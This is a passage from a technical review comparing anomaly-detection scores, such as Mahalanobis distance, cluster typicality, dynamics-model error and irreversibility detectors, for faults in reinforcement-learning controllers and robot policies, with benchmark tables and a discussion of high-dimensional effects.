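Distance and density scores usually depend only on the current state, while many other detectors for controllers also use actions, predictions or recent readings.

One strong alternative is the prediction error of a dynamics model. For their probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), Haider and colleagues train five neural networks, each on a different random sample of transitions from normal operation. Given the current state and action, each network outputs a Gaussian distribution for the next state. The detector draws 200 samples from each distribution and measures how far these 1,000 samples lie from the actual next state. In the earlier free-fall example, stronger gravity changed the next velocity reading by only 0.005, so PEDM can detect that fault if its ordinary prediction errors are well below this.

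Ensemble disagreement measures how much several models' predictions differ. They tend to differ most where training data are sparse. The score doesn't depend on the state that actually follows, so altered physics doesn't affect it until the controller reaches unusual states.

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a state into fewer numbers and then reconstructs the state from them. Reconstruction error is the difference between the original state and the reconstruction. An autoencoder trained on normal states should reconstruct abnormal ones less accurately, but a flexible autoencoder sometimes reconstructs them well.

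Policy entropy, the score that Sedlmeier and colleagues use, measures how evenly the controller spreads its probability over the possible actions. For the lander with the dead tilt sensor, Qian and colleagues' four formulas give an entropy of 0.60 bits, out of a maximum of 2. The entropy would also be 0.60 bits for a healthy lander that really is upright at that height and speed, because the controller would receive the same eight numbers. Entropy, like typicality, therefore cannot distinguish the two cases.

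Time-series features summarise a window of recent readings. DEXTER, a detector by Nasvytis and colleagues, computes 794 features from the last ten values of each reading, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. An isolation forest then repeatedly splits the training windows at random feature values. It rates a new window as anomalous if a few splits separate it from the rest. DEXTER does this for each reading separately and averages the results, so it can miss two readings that contradict each other.

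### Nine faults on a lunar lander

Mittag and colleagues published OOD-RL-Bench in July 2026. They trained one lander controller, which achieved an average return of about 230, and fitted eight detectors to 30 healthy flights. They then tested nine faults on 20 flights each, with up to 500 steps per flight and the fault starting at step 166. These are the averages over the nine faults, with AUROC and FPR95 based on healthy scores from the same time steps:

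| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 | Detection delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics model (PEDM) | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |
| Kernel density | 0.730 | 61% | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 64% | 132 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 67% | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74% | 109 |
| Divergence of neighbouring trajectories | 0.539 | 74% | 262 |
| Cumulative sum of deviations | 0.495 | 81% | 146 |

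The dynamics model has the best AUROC but the longest delay. Mittag and colleagues set its alarm threshold at the highest score on held-out healthy data, and many faulty transitions score below that.

The averages conceal large differences between faults:

| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise on all readings | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% |
| Readings that drop to zero at random | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0% |
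| Readings shuffled across time | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% |
| Regime switch (all readings shift and vary more) | Kernel density | 0.997 | 1% |
| Stuck engine command | Kernel density | 0.919 | 51% |
| Every change in state enlarged | Dynamics model | 0.927 | 17% |
| Changes enlarged gradually | Dynamics model | 0.869 | 49% |
| Delayed observations | Dynamics model | 0.697 | 85% |
| Changes enlarged only when the main engine fires | Dynamics model | 0.636 | 88% |

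The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.981 for the regime switch and 0.889 for the stuck engine. Its average over all nine faults was 0.649, so it averaged only 0.57 for the other seven.

The regime switch suits a distance score because it shifts all eight readings at once, by two standard deviations each at full strength. If the readings were independent, the squared distance of a healthy state would average 8, with a standard deviation of 4, and the shift would raise the average to 40. With one cluster, η = 8 and a fuzzifier of 2, the typicality of a state at the average squared distance would fall from 0.50 to 0.17.

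In the last fault in the table, which Mittag and colleagues call action-conditioned dynamics, each state looks ordinary, but the change from one state to the next is wrong only on steps when the controller fires the main engine. Even the dynamics model, which receives both states and the action, did little better than chance. Its average delay was 334 steps, the full remainder of the flight, so it raised no alarm in any of the 20 flights.

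Both scores on single states detected the stuck engine well, even though it is a fault in the action channel. The engine keeps repeating a command, which soon moves the craft into states it would never reach on a healthy flight. Mittag and colleagues warn that the kernel density score detects these states and does not diagnose the engine fault itself.

Time-series features performed best when a fault disturbed the order of readings. Shuffled readings are still real values, but they jump from one to another. These jumps are obvious over a window of time steps, though a single state may not reveal them.

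Mittag and colleagues added five of the nine faults, including noise, dropout and delay, to recordings of healthy flights, so the controller never reacted to the false readings. In a real flight, a false reading would lead to poor actions and then to stranger states, which might make the fault easier for a typicality score to detect.

### One mean or several clusters

The Mahalanobis detector in OOD-RL-Bench fits a single mean to the whole flight, which is a poor summary of a flight that starts high above the ground and ends at rest on a pad. Its results therefore do not test typicality scores that use several clusters.

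When Mittag and colleagues labelled the last two-thirds of fault-free flights as faulty, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of about 0.67 and kernel density had one of 0.38. Late states therefore tended to score as less typical than early ones under the Mahalanobis distance, but more typical under kernel density. This is probably because a landed craft produces many nearly identical states, which are densely packed but far from the flight's average. A separate cluster for landed craft would correct the error in the Mahalanobis distance, so several clusters might well do better than one.

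Haider and colleagues tested both a single Gaussian and a mixture of several, which is the closest published comparison on controllers. For minor faults, which changed returns by at most 1%, these were the AUROCs:

| Task | Single Gaussian | Mixture of Gaussians |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Running robot (HalfCheetah) | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Robot arm that pushes an object | 0.23 | 0.32 |

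A fault with almost no effect should give an AUROC of about 0.5, so the values near 0.25 need another explanation. Haider and colleagues compared steps from before and after the fault began in the same run. If the first states of every run are more unusual than the later ones, a score will fall during the run with or without a fault. The figures therefore provide little evidence on whether using several clusters helps.

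Gaussian mixtures can also describe a controller's internal activations. *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* (2021) fitted them to the activations of trained policies in their training environments and reports that they worked well. It aimed to choose among policies trained in simulation, not to raise alarms while one was running.

### Six tasks and fifteen detectors

A few months after OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) extended the comparison to fifteen detectors and six tasks in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained ten controllers for each task, so the results depend less on the quirks of any one controller. They also set the size of each fault by its measured effect on the data before testing any detector.

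Only four faults met the criteria in all six tasks: noise, dropout, the regime switch and the stuck actuator. Acrobot is a two-link pendulum that must swing upward, and Breakout is a simplified video game whose screen Mittag and colleagues convert into 128 numbers. Here are the average AUROCs for the four faults.

| Task | Readings | Mahalanobis distance | Kernel density | Dynamics model (PEDM) | Irreversibility detector |
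|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 6 | 0.645 | 0.696 | 0.904 | 0.951 |
| Lunar lander | 8 | 0.753 | 0.816 | 0.885 | 0.934 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.890 | 0.769 | 0.969 | 0.986 |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | 27 | 0.916 | 0.652 | 0.961 | 0.982 |
| Humanoid | 45 | 0.959 | 0.666 | 0.981 | 0.988 |
| Breakout | 128 | 0.797 | 0.693 | 0.805 | 0.909 |
| Average | | 0.827 | 0.715 | 0.917 | 0.958 |

The Mahalanobis distance did much better here than its average of 0.649 in OOD-RL-Bench, partly because three of the four shared faults alter the readings directly and the fourth drives the system into unusual states.

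The Mahalanobis distance detected faults better on robots with more readings. Small shifts add up when a fault affects every reading. If a fault shifts each of D independent readings by half a standard deviation, the squared distance rises by D/4 on average, while its normal standard deviation is √(2D). The rise is 0.5 of these standard deviations with 8 readings and 1.2 with 45. A fault in a single sensor would be harder to detect with more readings, because each additional healthy reading adds variation that helps to hide it.

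Kernel density detected faults better than the Mahalanobis distance on the two tasks with the fewest readings and worse on the other four. Neither did well on Acrobot. Four of Acrobot's six readings are the cosine and sine of the two joint angles, so each pair lies on a circle. If both readings in a pair drop to zero, they give an impossible position at the circle's centre, where a score based on a single mean can fail as it does for the swinging pendulum.

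### Faults that preserve ordinary states

Mittag and colleagues also report faults that met their criteria in only some of the tasks. These AUROCs show more clearly what a score on single states misses:

| Fault | Task | Mahalanobis distance | Kernel density | Dynamics model (PEDM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed observations | Lander | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| Delayed observations | Breakout | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
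| Dynamics altered for some actions | Acrobot | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Dynamics altered for some actions | Breakout | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Every change in state enlarged | Lander | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Every change in state enlarged | Acrobot | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Every change in state enlarged | Breakout | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Shuffled readings | Lander | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Shuffled readings | Humanoid | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.96 |

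Both scores performed at chance on delayed observations, as expected, because these observations are genuine states that arrive late. More clusters would not help, since every delayed state would still lie close to a prototype.

Shuffling the readings keeps each one within its usual range but disrupts the relationships between them. The Mahalanobis distance detected this fault well for the humanoid and poorly for the lander, so its usefulness depends on how strongly a system's readings vary together.

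Enlarged changes were hard to detect with distance scores on the lander and Acrobot but not in Breakout. Mittag and colleagues applied the Breakout fault to the observations rather than the underlying game, which probably pushed the readings directly outside their normal range.

### Whether the reverse model helps

The irreversibility detector combines two neural networks. A forward network estimates how likely the next state is, given the current state and action. A reverse network estimates how likely the current state is, given the next state and the action. The detector subtracts one log-likelihood from the other:

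i = log q_f(next state | state, action) − log q_r(state | next state, action)

Some transitions are hard to predict in both directions even on healthy runs, and Mittag and colleagues hoped that the subtraction would cancel this shared difficulty. The detector then measures how far i lies from its healthy average at the same time step, in standard deviations:

z = |i − μ(t)| / σ(t)

The final score is the average of z over the last 20 steps.

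The reverse network was unnecessary. With the forward network alone and the same later steps, the AUROC was 0.002 higher, which is not significant, and alarms came about two steps sooner. Mittag and colleagues therefore recommend the forward version. Averaging over 20 steps instead of one gave most of the benefit, raising the AUROC by 0.040 for medium-sized faults. Using a separate healthy average for each time step instead of one overall average added 0.009.

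Typicality scores could also use averaging and the time-step correction. Mittag and colleagues applied both to a Mahalanobis distance computed from the state and action together. Its AUROC was 0.862, compared with 0.827 for the plain distance on states. Among individual tasks, the AUROC rose from 0.645 to 0.871 on Acrobot but fell from 0.753 to 0.683 on the lander. Adding this score to the irreversibility detector did not improve the detector.

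Because the correction uses an absolute value, that version of the distance also gives a high anomaly score to a state unusually close to the mean, as a typical-set test would. It therefore no longer ranks states in the same order as typicality.

### False alarms, delay and cost

Even methods with a good AUROC raised frequent false alarms. The FPR95, averaged over the six tasks and four shared faults, was 39% for the Mahalanobis distance and 61% for kernel density, compared with 22% for the dynamics model and 13% for the irreversibility detector. At the lander's fifty steps per second, even 13% would mean six or seven false alarms per second.

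Mittag and colleagues measured delay with a different threshold. For nearly all detectors, about 5% of healthy steps exceeded it. The irreversibility detector raised its first alarm after 11 steps on average, the dynamics model after 13, kernel density after 47 and the Mahalanobis distance after 53. A detector that raised alarms on a random 5% of steps would raise its first after about 19 steps on average. The two single-state scores can be slower than that because consecutive states are similar, so their alarms tend to come in bursts with long gaps between them.

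Distance scores take very little time to compute. The Mahalanobis distance took 0.04 microseconds per transition, kernel density took 38 and the dynamics model took 222. But the lander has 20,000 microseconds between steps, so speed is a reason to prefer a distance score over most rivals only if the hardware is very limited or the control loop is much faster. The exception is DEXTER, which took between 4,000 and 117,000 microseconds depending on the task.

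### How an apparent gain shrank

Mittag and colleagues also compared the irreversibility detector with a version that ignores actions. In a pilot study with one controller, they compared scores from before and after the fault began in the same run, and using actions appeared to raise the AUROC by 0.09. In the main study, they used ten controllers per task and compared scores after the fault began with healthy scores from the same time steps, and the gain was 0.010.

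Comparing scores within the same run can favour detectors whose scores drift upward over time. On fault-free runs, eight of the fifteen detectors gave significantly different scores before and after the step at which a fault would have begun. These included the dynamics model, the scores on single states and the irreversibility detector, but not the version without actions. Drift unrelated to faults may therefore have exaggerated the benefit of using actions in the pilot. But the main study also used more controllers, so the change in comparison may not account for the whole reduction.

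### Earlier benchmarks

Most earlier results come from comparisons within the same run, so they are less reliable guides to how well a detector recognises a fault.

In 2020, Sedlmeier and colleagues tested policy entropy on automatically generated environments and found it highly competitive with standard detectors that learn only from normal data.

A year later, Danesh and Fern added eight types of fault to seven tasks with 4 to 28 readings. They avoided faults that made the controller fail soon after onset, since a crash is trivial to detect and a warning is useful only before it. Their main detector used past observations to predict 1, 10 or 20 steps ahead. Averaged over all faults, the three horizons performed similarly, but longer ones helped with slow sensor drift. They also delay detection by at least the length of the horizon, which for 20 steps is 0.4 seconds on the lander.

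Nasvytis and colleagues focused on noise whose errors persist from step to step. Their runs contained noise from the start, and at the onset of the fault they changed only how strongly successive errors were correlated. If the noise stays the same size, a single state contains almost no evidence of this change, so a typicality score on single states should fail to detect it. The dynamics model also did poorly, with an average AUROC of 0.59 when the noise affected observations and 0.57 when it affected the state itself. DEXTER, which uses ten steps at a time, was the best detector in 28 of these 30 tests.

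The order reversed for severe faults without correlated noise. Nasvytis and colleagues tested five of these on the pole-balancing task, and AUROCs were between 0.90 and 1.00 for the dynamics model and between 0.55 and 0.71 for DEXTER. For minor versions of the same faults, DEXTER's AUROCs were all between 0.72 and 0.76. It is odd for a detector to do better on every minor fault than on its severe version, and such uniform results could reflect elapsed time. However, DEXTER's scores did not drift on fault-free runs in Mittag and colleagues' later study of other tasks, so the cause remains uncertain.

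Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, replaced DEXTER's 794 features with two: the average of each reading over the last ten steps, and a similarity score. In twelve tests with noisy observations, the average AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.86, and training time fell from 20 minutes to about 2 seconds. The similarity score compares the latest reading with the others in the same window. It is proportional to exp(−d/σ²), where d is a sum of squared differences, so it has the same form as the exponential version of typicality, but it doesn't use a prototype from the training data. It therefore measures how steady a signal is, and a sensor stuck at an absurd value would get the highest possible similarity. Aljaafari and colleagues rely on the window average to detect such a shift.

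## How well do the scores work on camera images and large robot models?

The lander's controller receives eight numbers per step, but a colour camera with 640 × 480 pixels produces 921,600 per image. Distances between raw images are a poor measure of how similar the scenes are, because a small camera movement changes most of the pixels while the scene stays the same. Scores for camera-based controllers therefore use a representation of the image, taken from either a layer of the controller or a separate image encoder.

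As with simulated faults, the evidence comes from scores equivalent to cluster typicality. Most of them measure the distance to a single mean or to the nearest of several clusters.

### One cluster per action

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents that play six Atari video games from screen images. Their detector works as follows:

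1. Record the activations in the last layer before the agent's output, and reduce them to the 50 directions with the largest variance.
2. Group the recorded states by the action that the agent chose, and compute a mean and covariance for each group.
3. Score a new state by its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest group.
4. Flag the state if its score exceeds 67.5, because 95% of samples from a 50-dimensional Gaussian stay below this value.

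This score has the same form as Dale and Keller's version of typicality. With a fuzzifier of 2, flagging every state whose maximum typicality is below 0.0146 would raise the same alarms.

Zhang and colleagues compared this detector with plain Euclidean distance, with a version in which all actions share one covariance, and with a robust version. The robust version estimates each mean and covariance from the most compact subset of a group, so that stray points have little influence. Half of the test states were abnormal, so a detector that never raises an alarm is right 50% of the time. These are the average accuracies over the six games:

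| Abnormal states | Euclidean distance | Shared covariance | Separate covariances | Robust version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 50% | 55% | 57% | 87% |
| Adversarial changes | 71% | 94% | 95% | 95% |
| Frames from other games | 52% | 57% | 59% | 86% |

The adversarial changes push the agent toward its least likely action, and every version that used covariances detected them well. Frames from a different game were much harder to detect. With separate covariances, accuracy was below 52% in eight of the twelve pairs of games.

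An accuracy near 50% may mean only that the threshold was too high, not that the ranking was poor. On the racing game Enduro, accuracy levelled off at 99.4% for the ordinary version and 95.9% for the robust one. If both caught every abnormal state at that point, their false-alarm rates were 1.2% and 8.2%. Some of the robust version's advantage may therefore come from producing larger distances at the same threshold. In this comparison, the data used to fit the detectors contained no abnormal states, so the robust version had no outliers to resist.

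Even the robust version failed in one case. For the agent that plays Asterix, its accuracy on Space Invaders frames was 46.4%, which means it flagged fewer of the foreign frames than of the normal ones. Training shapes the last layer to choose actions, and a foreign image can evidently produce ordinary activations there.

### Distances inside robot policies

Sala Sisó, Silvério and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap*, used a similar score on a humanoid robot that moves bags of chips from a box to a shop shelf. They fine-tuned GR00T N1.6, a large model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. They computed the score from the encoded state of the robot's body, without using the images. The body state consists of 17 numbers for the arm joints, the waist and the opening of each hand. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the encoded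 state to the nearest component of a mixture of Gaussians fitted to the encoded training states. They chose a mixture because there are several valid ways to do the task, and a single Gaussian would flag some of them as abnormal.

Sala Sisó and colleagues used the score to investigate a drop in performance. Their first usable policy was trained on 81 human demonstrations and succeeded in 32% of 50 attempts. After a round of further training that included the robot's own attempts and human corrections, the success rate rose to 42%, but after a second round it fell to 22%. The score indicated that the refined policies were reaching states that were rare in the demonstrations. The researchers believe that the robot's own attempts had come to dominate the training data.

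The drift cannot fully explain the drop, because they report drift for the refined policies in general, and the first refined policy did better than the original. With 50 attempts per policy, the 95% confidence intervals for the two refined policies overlap (29% to 56% and 13% to 35%). They argue that the policy is likely to mishandle a distant state, but give no AUROC or detection rate to support this. A bag in an unusual place cannot affect the score until the robot's body moves differently.

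*Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (Moletta, Welle and colleagues, 2025) uses a score that covers camera images. A robot arm scoops rice from one bowl into another, controlled by a diffusion policy, which is a diffusion model that generates movements. The policy bases each movement on a representation of 1,056 numbers, 1,024 from images and 32 from the robot's pose. The researchers fitted one robust Gaussian to the representations of the training data and scored each new observation by its Mahalanobis distance from that Gaussian. This score is equivalent to typicality with one cluster.

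A sample from a 1,056-dimensional Gaussian typically lies at a distance of about 32 from the mean. In the trial that Moletta and colleagues examined closely, two good policies started at distances of around 40. The weakest policy's distance peaked at about 160 after 25 seconds, when the spoon moved outside the target bowl and the robot got stuck. The distance also peaked near the end of the two good runs, probably because the robot stopped abruptly and shook the camera. A monitor that reacted to every peak would have raised a false alarm in those runs.

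### Predicting failure with k-means clusters

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test of cluster distance on robot policies in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*. The five tasks were sorting blocks, stacking blocks, pushing a T-shaped object and, on real robots, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. To create unfamiliar situations, the researchers changed the size of the blocks, the position of the targets, or the starting position of the rope or chair.

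One detector takes the image encoder's output during successful runs, reduces it to its principal components and groups the results with k-means. Its score is the distance from a new observation to the nearest cluster centre, which gives the same ranking as maximum typicality with equal scales. Römer and colleagues summed each detector's scores over a window of recent steps and set the threshold using 50 successful runs per simulated task and 10 per real one.

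They compared it with several rivals:

- A density model learns to convert normal representations into Gaussian noise. Its score is the squared length of the noise vector.
- In random network distillation, one network learns to copy the output of a fixed random network on normal inputs. The copying error tends to be larger on unfamiliar inputs.
- Action entropy measures how widely the policy's proposed movements scatter when it generates many of them for the same observation. Entropy can stay low if the movements form a few tight groups, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right.
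- Their own method, FIPER, predicts failure only if both random network distillation and action entropy exceed their thresholds.

The test measured how well each detector predicted failure, not how well it recognised unfamiliar inputs. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failed runs flagged and the share of successful runs not flagged. Random guessing would score 0.5 on average.

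| Task | Nearest cluster | Density model | Network distillation | Action entropy | FIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Stacking | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| T-shaped object | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Rope | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Chair | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Average | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

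Cluster distance was the best method for stacking but the worst on average. It flagged 76% of successful runs, so its average of 0.61 implies that it caught about 98% of failures. For the chair, it flagged practically every run at the first step.

The choice of settings may have contributed to these false alarms. For each method, Römer and colleagues picked the window length and type of threshold that scored best on a measure that rewards early warnings. Cluster distance gave its warnings after only 9% of the maximum run length on average. Settings chosen for accuracy alone might have produced fewer false alarms. They also chose the settings using the same tasks for which they report results, so all the methods might do somewhat worse on a new task.

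### Shifts that separate from normal data but not from each other

Cluster distance did much better in *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (Zhao, 2026). The controllers planned actions from camera images, using a learned model of the dynamics, to make a simulated two-legged walker walk and a simulated cheetah run. The faults made the torso three to eight times as heavy.

Zhao computed the scores with an encoder that played no part in controlling the robot. The encoder is a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a network that learns to predict representations of later observations instead of their pixels. It converts a few consecutive frames into a vector, which Zhao reduced to 64 dimensions. For the walker, the score was the Mahalanobis distance to the mean of normal data, which is equivalent to typicality with one cluster. For the cheetah, the score came from a mixture of 16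 Gaussians.

Both scores had an AUROC of at least 0.99. At a 5% false alarm rate, they detected more than 95% of inputs for every torso weight, including three weights that Zhao had not used for calibration. The FPR95 was therefore below 5%, compared with an average of 39% for the Mahalanobis distance in Mittag and colleagues' six tasks.

This test was easy in one respect, because the walker performed so badly. Its average return was 26 with a torso three times as heavy, but stayed above 930 under some milder changes. A walker with a return of 26 has probably fallen over, and a fallen walker looks very different from a walking one, so the score may have detected the failure itself. Zhao does not report a detection delay, so it is unclear whether an alarm would have come before the fall.

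Distinguishing one shift from another was much harder. In the walker's representation, the centre of the normal data was 20.6 from the centre for a tripled torso weight and 23.3 from the centre for a weight five times normal, but the two shifted centres were only 5.0 apart. Zhao also compared the spread of the points within each cluster with the distance between centres. For a shifted cluster and its nearest shifted neighbour, the spread was 8.1 times the distance on the walker and 4.3 times on the cheetah. For normal and shifted clusters, the spread was less than the distance.

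To see how severe this overlap is, suppose two Gaussian clusters have the same standard deviation along the line between their centres. If that standard deviation is 8.1 times the distance between the centres, position along the line separates the clusters with an AUROC of only 0.53. If it is 4.3 times the distance, the AUROC is 0.57.

Zhao tested how well eight detectors, including Gaussian mixtures, the Mahalanobis distance, nearest-neighbour distance and an isolation forest, could distinguish new torso weights from known ones. Their AUROCs were between 0.48 and 0.67. Since such different methods all failed, Zhao blames the representation. Walkers with different torso weights may also fall in much the same way, which could leave little difference to detect.

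A typicality score based only on normal prototypes does not need to tell faults apart. But a monitor that adds a prototype for each known fault, to name the fault or choose a correction, would often pick the wrong fault.

### Does distance predict failure?

Zhao also tested four other changes on the walker, and these tests help separate unfamiliarity from harm. In these tests, the program assigned each input to the nearest of three centres: one for normal conditions, one for a torso three times as heavy, and one for a torso five times as heavy.

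| Change | Average return | Average distance to normal centre | Inputs assigned to normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damping doubled | 976 | 9.8 | 99.6% |
| Friction set to 0.2 | 935 | 10.0 | 98.9% |
| Motor gear ratio cut to 0.3 | 63 | 16.7 | 45.7% |
| Torso twice as heavy | 40 | 18.7 | 29.8% |

The changes that did more harm also produced larger distances. If the aim is to predict failure, treating the first two changes as normal is right. But the program also assigned nearly half of the inputs with weak motors to the normal centre, although the average return had collapsed. Assigning inputs to the nearest centre is a crude rule, because an input can be far from all the normal data and still be closer to the normal centre than to the other two. The stricter threshold that allowed 5% false alarms might have caught more of these inputs, but Zhao does not report that test.

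The rice-scooping results are more mixed. Moletta and colleagues trained five policies, some of them partly on takeovers, short recordings in which a person corrected the robot when it was about to fail. These are the average amounts of rice that each policy moved in 45 seconds:

| Training data | Rice moved |
|---|---|
| 20 demonstrations | 4.0 g |
| 40 demonstrations | 19.8 g |
| 20 demonstrations and 20 takeovers | 35.4 g |
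| 60 demonstrations | 41.0 g |
| 20 demonstrations and 40 takeovers | 49.2 g |

The worst policy had the highest average distance. But the two policies with 40 recordings had similar average distances, although one moved 79% more rice than the other. The two policies with 60 recordings also had similar average distances, although one moved 20% more rice. Moletta and colleagues conclude that the distance is more useful for identifying states where the robot is stuck than for predicting final performance. Each policy also had its own representation and Gaussian, so equal distances for two policies don't necessarily mean equal unfamiliarity.

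Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *GEM*, studied agents that operate phones and computers using screenshots and written instructions. They fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that processes images and text, on a set of Android tasks called AITZ. Within this familiar data, the agent's actions tended to be correct more often when the input was farther from the centre of all the inputs, apart from a slight dip at middle distances. Wu and colleagues suggest that distant inputs are easier to learn because they are harder to confuse with others.

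This does not contradict the rice-scooping result. The Android inputs came from the same data set as the agent's training data, so even the distant ones were probably similar to something in training, whereas the stuck robot's distance was about four times the starting distance of the good policies. A large distance may therefore be a poor predictor of failure until it exceeds the range of the training data. A threshold set within that range could flag the inputs that the agent handles best.

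To detect unfamiliar tasks, Wu and colleagues fitted a mixture of one-dimensional Gaussians to the distances from the centre. They flagged an input if its distance was more than a chosen number of standard deviations from every peak in the mixture. This method can therefore also flag an input that is unusually close to the centre, as a typical-set test can, so it does not rank inputs the way typicality does.

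Wu and colleagues tested the method on eight other data sets of phone, desktop and web tasks. It told familiar from unfamiliar inputs with 100% accuracy on five of them, and its lowest accuracy was 89.5%. The 100% results may partly reflect differences in screen layout or image format between data sets. Accuracy also depended heavily on the model that supplied the representations. On phone tasks, it was 99.5% with Qwen2-VL-7B but 33% with two OS-Atlas models, which had already been trained on most of the phone data. It was 29% with LLaVA-1.5, which they say represents images too coarsely.

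The choice of layer also mattered. A simpler score based on the last layer's representations had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.68 on the three platforms, and using the best layer raised them to between 0.76 and 0.90. The ninth of 28 layers was best in four of the eight data sets. Nobody can compare layers on a fault that has not yet occurred, so the last-layer results may be closer to what an untuned monitor would achieve. Even with the best layer, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar tasks also accepted between 32% and 49% of unfamiliar ones.

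### Training the policy to expose unfamiliar images

Instead of adding a score to a finished policy, Wang, Loo and Hsu (2025), in *InFeR*, retrain the policy so that its representation is better suited to detection. Their policies steer a robot using camera images. For each image, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for every dimension of the representation. Training rewards the policy for copying the demonstrated actions and penalises it for moving the representation away from a Gaussian with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The policy should therefore keep only the information it needs for steering. The penalty also serves as the anomaly score:

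S = ½ Σᵢ (μᵢ² + σᵢ² − 1 − ln σᵢ²)

If the variances were the same for every image, this score would rank images by the distance of μ from zero. It would then be equivalent to typicality with a single cluster whose prototype is at zero. Training moves normal inputs toward this prototype, whereas the earlier methods look for prototypes in an existing representation.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 180 ten-second recordings. Half of them contained a failure after eight seconds (a blacked-out camera, a blocked path or an obstacle that suddenly appeared nearby). Half of the recordings came from new places, so a good detector had to tolerate some harmless unfamiliarity. The better of their two policies detected failures more accurately than a normalizing flow, random network distillation and several autoencoders. The choice of score also mattered, even with the same trained network. For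 one autoencoder, the formula above worked better than reconstruction error.

Tests on a real four-legged robot included 20 trials for each type of failure. The detector caught every blacked-out camera and blocked path, and 90% of the sudden obstacles. These trials all contained a failure, so they provide little information about false alarms. Retraining lowered the success rate slightly on one of two ordinary navigation tasks, from 90% to 80%.

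### Learning from recorded failures

A monitor can learn what precedes failures if recordings of them are available. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, did this for three large robot models, OpenVLA, LingBot-VLA and π0.5. They trained a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activations as a long list of features, almost all zero at any moment. They kept the features that reliably matched a describable fact, such as "the gripper is near the bowl" or "the gripper will close next".

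For each of these features, the monitor records whether it is active now, how often it was active over three recent periods, and how often it switches on and off. A linear formula, fitted to successful and failed runs, turns these numbers into a failure score. The main rival was a similar monitor that used all of the layer's activations. These are the AUROCs:

| Policy and task | All activations | Named features |
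|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, spatial tasks | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OpenVLA, object tasks | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| OpenVLA, goal tasks | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| π0.5, simulated tasks | 0.988 | 0.991 |
| π0.5, real robot, pot and lid | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| π0.5, real robot, stacking cups | 0.61 | 0.60 |

For π0.5 in simulation, the named features cut the share of successful runs with a false alarm from 6% to 3%. Their median warning came 10 steps after the failure began, compared with 25 for all activations. Without each feature's history, the AUROC on OpenVLA's object and goal tasks fell by 0.08 to 0.13.

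On the real robot, the results were too uncertain to show that either monitor did better than chance. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to short recordings, because the operator stopped each failing run about two seconds after it went wrong. Only 9% to 14% of the frames in these runs showed the failure, compared with about 65% for OpenVLA. A different version of the monitor did better, with AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.70. It detected 8 of 11 failures with the pot and lid and raised one false alarm. In the cup-stacking task, it detected every failure on the second cup and none on the first.

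Ahmed and colleagues did not test a distance score, so their results do not show how much the labelled failures improved detection over typicality. Their monitor needs those labels, but it can learn from them that some unusual activations are harmless. A score fitted only to normal data flags every departure from its clusters.

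## Why do the scores weaken as the number of dimensions grows?

The same typicality formula behaves very differently on the lunar lander's eight readings than on the 1,056 numbers that represent each observation in Moletta and colleagues' rice-scooping policy. In high dimensions, a fixed threshold can flag every input, a fault in one direction can go unnoticed among the others, distances become nearly equal, and there may be too little data to estimate the clusters. These problems often occur together, but a remedy for one may not fix another.

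The effects are easy to calculate for Gaussian data. In D dimensions, the squared Mahalanobis distance d² of an ordinary input from its cluster's centre has mean D and standard deviation √(2D). Vowels notes that these squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution, which gives the exact percentage of ordinary inputs within any given distance of the centre.

### Thresholds that flag every input

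With Dale and Keller's formula and a fuzzifier of 2, typicality is 1/(1 + d²). At the average squared distance, it is therefore 1/(1 + D), which shrinks as dimensions are added. A threshold of 0.05 flags every input with d² above 19:

| Dimensions | Typicality at the average squared distance | Ordinary inputs below 0.05 | Threshold for 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.11 | 1.5% | 0.061 |
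| 16 | 0.059 | 27% | 0.037 |
| 32 | 0.030 | 97% | 0.021 |
| 512 | 0.0019 | practically 100% | 0.0018 |

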